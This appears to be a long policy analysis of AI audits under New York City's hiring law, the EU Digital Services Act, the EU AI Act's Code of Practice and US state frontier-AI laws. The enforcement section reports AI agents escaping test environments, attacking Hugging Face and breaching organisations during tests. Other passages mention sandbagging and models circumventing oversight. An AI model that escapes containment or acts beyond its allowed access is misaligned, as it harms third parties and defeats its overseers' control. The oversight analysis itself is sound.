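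It is less clear whether the law applies when a recruiter asks the model to summarise each résumé. A summary isn't obviously a score, category or recommendation, so the employer could plausibly decide that the law doesn't cover it. But a summary that omits a candidate's best job could hurt their chances as much as a low score, and the auditor would have no number to analyse.

The model's developer can't calculate the ratio for this employer on its own. It may not know that a customer uses the model for hiring, and it probably doesn't know the applicants' sex or race or who got an interview. The employer has the decisions, and a vendor in between may have the scores. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed struggled to get data from a vendor, and using a language model can involve another company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules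 leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

The result also applies only to the combination of model, instructions and cut-off that was tested. An employer that adds "prefer candidates without career breaks" to its instructions could change the ratio for women without any change to the model. The rule requires an audit every year but does not explain when an updated model becomes a new tool, so an employer might still rely on an audit from January after the developer replaces the model in March.

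A developer could run a different test before release, giving each of 1,000 invented résumés a typically white name and then a typically Black name, and asking the model whom to interview. If the model recommends 400 people under the first set of names and 300 under the second, the ratio is again 0.75. This time the names caused the gap, since nothing else differed. But the test covers only one set of instructions and invented applicants, and it would miss bias against graduates of historically Black colleges, for example, unless the developer also varied the colleges.

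Most people use language models for things other than hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of these models' decisions concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring, and looks for disparities in everyday activities instead. The impact ratio can sometimes measure these disparities. If the invented chat assistant for lonely users names a helpline in 198 of 200 crisis conversations in English but only 150 of 200 in Bengali, the ratio for Bengali speakers is 0.76. The developer can calculate this because it knows the language of each conversation and has defined what the assistant should do. To calculate a ratio for emotional dependence, it would first have to decide what to count, and then find out what happened to users after they closed the app.

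## Platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates services as very large if they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated ChatGPT, which is slightly newer than the law, in August 2026. DSA auditors can demand almost any data the company holds, but they have no formula for judging whether it has properly assessed, say, the risks to children. Auditors under New York's hiring law, by contrast, have a formula but often can't get the data.

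### What Article 37 requires

The audit covers the duties in the DSA's third chapter and any official codes of conduct the company has signed. Some duties are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. The most open-ended are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the company to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

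Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives auditors access to all relevant data and premises and requires the company to answer their questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, extends this access to staff, subcontractors, algorithms and testing environments. An auditor of a video platform could therefore interview the engineers who work on its recommender system, the software that picks videos for each user, and run the system in a test environment.

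The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and can't sell it any such services for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts is still eligible.

For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, which the Commission defines as a high but not absolute level. There are three possible conclusions:

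- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify refusing. It publishes the audit report three months after the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can use the report in its supervision, but makes its own findings and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

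### Two rounds of results

Companies published the first audits in November 2024 and the second round about a year later. The figures below come mainly from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which is also one of the auditors.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 or 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
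| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG's chart shows negative opinions in 16 of 19 reports (84%) for 2024, whereas Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions. The two extra reports may be ones KPMG classed as having no overall opinion. Two designated services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025.

The overall opinion is little help in judging a service, because almost all services fail. If a company had 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each, its chance of avoiding any negative conclusion would be 0.94^60, or about 2%. The conclusions on single duties are more informative. In 2025, 43% of reports were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. None were negative on the duties specific to recommender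 systems, which are to disclose how they work and to offer one that does not use profiling.

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X and Wikipedia chose smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms. The independence rules allow this as long as the other work is unrelated to the audited matters, but a firm may still hesitate to upset a client that buys several services from it.

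Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round. Wikipedia kept its auditor, but went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. The percentages can't show whether Wikipedia's compliance got worse or its auditor got stricter.

### An audit of YouTube and an audit of X

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes how EY, in its first audit of YouTube, examined the recommender system without judging its effects on users.

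The criterion was Article 34, which requires YouTube to assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, including its recommender system. EY inspected the scores, thresholds and reasons YouTube had used to rate the probability and severity of each risk. It also read the recommender system's documentation and code, and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. The conclusions on YouTube's risk duties must have been positive, with or without comments, because Albert found negative conclusions only for X and withheld conclusions only for four other services.

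EY's comparison with the code is valuable because outsiders can't normally check whether a published description of an algorithm is true. But it doesn't show whether the algorithm recommends more videos about self-harm to a 14-year-old who has watched one. To find out, an auditor could create 200 test accounts with a teenager's viewing history, turn personalised recommendations off for half of them, and count the harmful videos each group receives. If, in a hypothetical result, 6% of the videos were harmful with personalisation and 1% without it, and YouTube had rated this risk as low, the auditor would have good reason to object. EY instead stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

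The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and allow them to do so at any time. Holznagel argues that the research, journalism and whistleblower evidence about recommender systems should give any auditor such doubts. This seems right, particularly since the auditors had a legal right to access that outside researchers usually lack.

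FTI was more critical of X. FTI applied the part of Article 34 that requires a platform to consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data influence each risk, and Albert reports that it found basic gaps in all four areas. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never produced the assessment. X treated its policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to assess whether leaving the posts up could also create risk. FTI reached negative conclusions on both X's assessment of risks and its reduction of them.

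FTI's negative conclusion shows that an auditor can find fault with a risk assessment before the Commission has explained what makes one good. It doesn't prove that X was more dangerous than YouTube, because FTI also mainly reviewed documents and procedures.

### Duties under investigation

The Commission was already investigating X when FTI reached these conclusions. Other auditors refused to judge duties under investigation. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their main risk duties. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 duties in total, including the protection of minors.

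The auditors explain that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 explicitly exempts duties under investigation, and that EY reported Facebook's full cooperation. The article does give the auditors some support, because it lets them withhold an opinion if they explain why. But the Commission might always have evidence that an auditor lacks, even before it opens a case. If that were a sufficient reason, auditors could decline to judge anything. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted auditors withholding opinions on duties under investigation.

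X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. The change of auditor replaced negative conclusions with none, although companies may change auditors for good reasons and some EU audit rules require rotation.

Auditors also reached different overall opinions in similar situations. In 2025, according to KPMG, X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it had no negative conclusion on any single duty. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. The Commission's rules tie a negative opinion to at least one negative conclusion, so X's result is hard to explain.

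### Benchmarks from the audited company

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving numbers. Facebook told EY that it interprets "timely" as 72 hours when it decides users' complaints. It counts seven violations in a year as "frequently" posting illegal content, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used the text of the law together with Meta's definitions. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY called a definition insufficient.

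Under this approach a company can pass by meeting a lenient standard that it wrote itself. Holznagel argues that a company's benchmarks can supply the measurements, but that the auditor has to decide what the law requires. This is difficult under the Commission's rules, because audit criteria should be based on the company's benchmarks, and a company that meets them should get "positive with comments" if the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks. An auditor who thinks seven violations is far too many could read this as an instruction to pass the company and add a comment.

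The auditors acknowledge the problem but mostly want the Commission to solve it. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* says that platforms interpreted terms differently, which led to significant variations, and KPMG sees a need for more guidance on systemic risks. The Commission has since published guidelines on protecting minors. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) say in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that platforms could use these guidelines as benchmarks, which auditors could then challenge. But the guidelines aren't binding, and they think it is not yet clear how far the third round of audits will apply them. The audit reports do make Facebook's definitions public, so anyone can object to them.

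### Whether regulators have contradicted the auditors

The best test of these audits would be to compare the auditors' positive conclusions with the Commission's later decisions, but so far there is little to compare. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. The Commission had been investigating these breaches since 2023, so BDO would have withheld its conclusions on them in the second round.

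DSA fines have since reached €870 million, including €550 million against AliExpress in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). AliExpress was another service whose first auditor withheld conclusions on risk, so these fines don't show that an auditor passed something the Commission later condemned. They aren't evidence that the auditors were right either, because the outcome of an investigation can't contradict an auditor who gave no conclusion on the duty being investigated.

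### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with this status (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

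The additional duties apply from January 2027. Under the Commission's audit rules, the first audited period starts four months after the company receives notice of the designation, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of that start. OpenAI's first report should therefore be complete by about January 2028 and published up to three months later. The auditor will have to judge OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks and the measures it takes to reduce them, as well as its compliance with more routine duties such as keeping a public archive of advertisements.

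It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets the designation as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate the two. It also argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 requires OpenAI to include in its risk assessment.

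This matters for the lonely users in the earlier example, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about grief may never trigger a web search. On the narrow reading, an auditor could examine which helplines ChatGPT finds online and ignore whether the user is becoming dependent on it. The broader reading fits the law's concern with mental well-being much better, but OpenAI will write the first risk assessment and can propose what it should cover.

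Independent researchers may be able to challenge that boundary. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using the same law to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Evidence from researchers could give an auditor reasonable doubts about an algorithm, which would make testing it compulsory.

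### The service and the model beneath it

Even on the broad reading, the auditor would audit ChatGPT as people in the EU use it, including the model's answers, the instructions OpenAI adds, the sources ChatGPT selects, the age checks and the advertisements. Two services built on the same model could deserve different conclusions if only one had effective protections for children.

The Commission's audit rules already address applications based on large language models. The auditor should first assess the company's internal controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. To explain a harmful answer, the auditor might have to examine the training data or compare several versions of the model. The purpose of examining the model this closely would still be to judge a risk from the service.

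A model audit would also cover dangerous capabilities when another company builds on the model or when OpenAI's staff use it before release. An auditor of ChatGPT would have no obvious duty to examine the internal evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, because those agents were not responding to users' search queries. The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (Mondaq, 2026) warns that the two sets of duties do not correspond neatly.

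The two kinds of audit overlap most when OpenAI replaces the model inside ChatGPT. The DSA requires a new risk assessment before a company introduces a function likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks, and a much more persuasive or affectionate model could plausibly qualify. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment, but did not name a feature that should have had one. ChatGPT's auditor will need to be more specific, because OpenAI may change the model several times before the first audit report appears.

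## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, including those behind services such as ChatGPT. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Unlike large platforms under the Digital Services Act, these companies don't have to hire an auditor. They send their evidence to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the public sees only a summary of it.

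### The Act, the Code and European standards

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

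These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The articles are short and leave much undefined, such as what counts as an adequate evaluation. The Code fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last concerns Article 55.

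Following a harmonised standard would give a provider stronger legal protection than following the Code. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests from bodies such as CEN and CENELEC and then formally recognises. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

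Signing the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing is weaker evidence than adherence, since a company could sign and then skip its evaluations.

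The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and confirms that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

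The Code is meant to serve until European standards come into effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. CEN and CENELEC's quality-management standard is only for high-risk AI systems, so OpenAI couldn't use it to show that it had properly evaluated a new model. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so ISO/IEC 42001 might help with the parts on staff responsibilities.

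### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The Act applies to companies whether or not they signed the Code.

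### From framework to incident report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter describes a sequence of steps, each of which produces a record for the next.

| Step | What the provider produces | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
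| Framework | A policy with measurable levels of risk and a response to each | The full text, within five business days of its approval |
| Risk identification | A list of risks, with scenarios for each | The results, in the model report |
| Model evaluation | Tests of what the model can do and tends to do | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation |
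| Safeguards | Measures against misuse, loss of control and theft | A description of the measures and how they meet the chapter's requirements |
| Model report | A detailed case that the remaining risk is acceptable | The full report, by the time the model goes on the market |
| Incident reports | An account of what happened, the cause and the response | A first report within 2 to 15 days |

The framework is the same kind of document as the safety frameworks that Zhu compared. At least once a year after releasing a model, the provider has to assess whether it followed its framework and record any instance in which it didn't. That record would be useful to an auditor, but the chapter requires the provider to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office would have to ask for the assessment.

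Every provider has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also has to look for other risks, including risks to public mental health. The developer of the invented chat assistant for lonely users would therefore have to consider emotional dependence, but it could conclude that the risk wasn't systemic and stop assessing it.

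When evaluating a model, the provider must draw out its full abilities and minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. For example, if criminals could give the model extra tools, the testers should do so too. The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This restriction can cover use by the company's own staff before release.

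As with ISO/IEC 42001, the provider sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but it must justify that limit in writing to a regulator. The chapter is more specific about protection against theft, which must withstand, among other threats, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one attack.

Requiring random samples in the model report is a simple safeguard, because a provider would have to cheat to show only flattering examples. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. The provider normally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to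 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees all the test results.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors its agents poorly may find out late and still meet the deadline.

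### When outsiders have to test a model

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, and the Code adds a requirement that outsiders take part. The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft called for sufficient independent testing before deployment by testers "such as" the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final text requires providers to use independent external evaluators, in addition to their own, whenever they carry out a full risk assessment. Providers must carry out this assessment before putting a model on the market and again when something undermines their earlier case for accepting the risk.

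An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's definition of independence, which doesn't mention money. A fee for one job probably wouldn't make an evaluator dependent, but a laboratory that earned most of its income from OpenAI would have trouble qualifying to test OpenAI's models.

Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, this can include:

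- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- the model's written reasoning and its internal computations
- the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power, and engineers who can fix bugs that make the model look less capable

The chapter says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It qualifies most of this access with "adequate" or "as appropriate", so a provider and an evaluator could read the same sentence very differently.

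A provider may do without outside evaluators for a given risk in two situations. In the first, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the models may materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full process. A model that advances the frontier should fail this test. But the chapter lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, so small increases could add up if a provider compares each model with the last. The provider would have to justify each comparison to the AI Office.

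In the second situation, the provider searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It may go ahead without one, but it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could repeat an earlier test and publish a different result.

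### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The form covers a model's size and design, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. It also shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, which are companies that build products on the model.

The two kinds of authority receive their items on request. Downstream providers get less, but enough to understand what the model can and can't do. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model could learn which uses the developer intended, but probably not how much electricity the training used. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form, but doesn't oblige them to. Most of the facts that OpenAI declined to disclose to the Foundation Model Transparency Index could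 therefore be in a form that the AI Office, but not researchers, may request.

### One commitment from text to evidence

Suppose a signatory releases a model with a system card in which it claims that an independent laboratory tested the model's cyber capabilities for two weeks before release. How much of this claim could anyone check?

A reader can see that two weeks, or ten business days, is half of the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate, and that the card mentions only one of the four risks. The reader can't tell from the card whether the laboratory tested the version without safeguards or found anything alarming. The reader may learn much more if the laboratory publishes its own report. The company has to publish only a summary of its model report, without sensitive commercial information, and only "insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

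The AI Office should already have the answers to most of these questions. In the full model report, the company has to describe the access the laboratory received, explain why it chose that laboratory and state whether the laboratory's findings influenced the release. It also has to include any available report from the laboratory, as far as confidentiality allows. For the other three risks, the company has to report who tested the model or state which exemption applied.

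If the answers are too vague, the AI Office has two powers that readers of the system card lack. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, such as the agreement with the laboratory, the logs showing which version it tested, and proof that the company searched for someone to test biological risks. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

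### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and require a provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. A technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects an order to stop using a system to hurt companies more than a fine.

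The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

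In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required on the incident. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

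Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had just asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, each company received two requests, and their replies arrived on 24 November.

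In December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly to begin in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information. The Commission had not fined either company.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that providers' duties run from when a model's main training starts until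 the model is retired. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

The Code supports the Commission's reading, because it commits signatories to assess risks during development and to track incidents over a model's whole life. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so it would be awkward for them to argue that a test inside the company was outside the AI Office's authority. But the Code can't extend the Act, and a company that never signed it could make the same argument without this difficulty.

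### Whether a confidential check is enough

Confidential reporting is justified partly because some evidence would be dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack might also help an attacker. The AI Office can read that account, ask for more information and punish a provider for a misleading answer, which is a far better check than comparing public system cards. It also doesn't have to rely entirely on what providers report. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

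Sceptics can point to the system's record so far. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. He may well be right, but without details the public has to trust him, as it would otherwise have to trust the companies.

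People outside a developer also have few ways to prompt a check. The AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so someone who suspects that a developer skipped its external evaluation can't use it. Downstream providers have their own channel, and insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may prove the most valuable of the three, because an engineer would know if the evaluators never got the access that the model report described.

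Confidential reporting verifies a developer's claim only if the AI Office checks it, and outsiders currently can't tell which claims it has checked. The AI Office could reduce this problem without revealing secrets by publishing, for each model, whether it had received a full report, which of the four risks outside evaluators had tested, and which exemption the provider had used for the rest.

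## American audit laws and the White House accord

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, whereas under the EU's AI Act a regulator checks what frontier developers report. The governor signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law goes "a significant step further" than those of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), because those states require disclosure but no audit. Congress is considering a bill with an audit requirement, and the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies.

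### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds are very similar to those in both laws, so the three states regulate largely the same companies.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches national and international standards. The Illinois law has the same requirement and doesn't name any standard that a developer must meet. A developer that wrote that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 only for staff training would have described its approach.

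Both laws also call for transparency reports and incident reports, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Neither has an equivalent of Illinois' compulsory audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show that they are competent and not controlled by the companies they assess. They also propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the agency will judge the auditors without having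 to decide how safe a model should be.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. The 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later one, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer might still hire a verifier to have evidence to show a judge. Dropping the immunity seems wise, because a finding about a model can go out of date within weeks.

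AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency. New York City's hiring law does not require auditors to have particular qualifications.

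| | SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Auditors that want state recognition | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | Frontier developers; audits only for large ones |
| What is judged | Disclosures, without an audit | The verifier's expertise and independence | The auditor's conduct and independence | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework |
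| Criteria | The law and the developer's framework | Criteria the agency has yet to write | Rules in the law | The law and the developer's framework |
| Who may audit | No audit required | A recognised verifier, if a developer wants one | Registered auditors | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| What is published | Frameworks and transparency reports | The agency's criteria | The registry | A summary and a redacted audit report |
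| Penalty | Civil penalties | Loss of recognition | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Start | January 2026; January 2027 | January 2027; criteria by January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

### What the Illinois auditor judges

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit.

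A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics in its framework, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and manages models that circumvent oversight. The developer must also comply with the framework, so auditors check whether it has kept its own promises. A first violation can cost it up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to need an audit.

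The auditor must employ or contract people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and its fee can't depend on the result. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they would also make the auditor's work hard to check later.

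### Auditing one framework

Suppose a developer's framework makes three promises:

1. Before every release, the company measures how much the model helps novices with laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. If it raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the company adds stronger safeguards before releasing the model.
2. The chief safety officer approves any extensive internal use of a new model.
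3. The company applies appropriate monitoring to its AI agents.

For the first promise, the auditor needs a complete list of the year's releases, because a model missing from the list would leave no faulty record to find. Billing records and public product pages could help check the company's list. For each model, the auditor must then confirm that the company tested the version it released and finished the test before release. If the result was over the limit, the auditor also needs evidence that the safeguards were working on the day of release.

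The result may be ambiguous. Suppose 32 of 60 novices succeed with the model's help and 21 of 60 succeed without it. The difference is 18 percentage points (53% − 35%), under the limit of 20. But with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 36 points. If the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the top of that interval, the auditor must either accept the company's interpretation or supply one.

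To check the second promise, the auditor could compare the date of the officer's approval with logs of when staff began using the model. Interviews would also help, since the officer may have approved a small trial that later grew much larger. The framework would need to define "extensive" for this to be a fair test.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements and describe any material deviations. An auditor who found one late approval among 50 could therefore report substantial compliance. The Act does not require an opinion on whether the developer's models are safe.

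### Vague promises and mid-year changes

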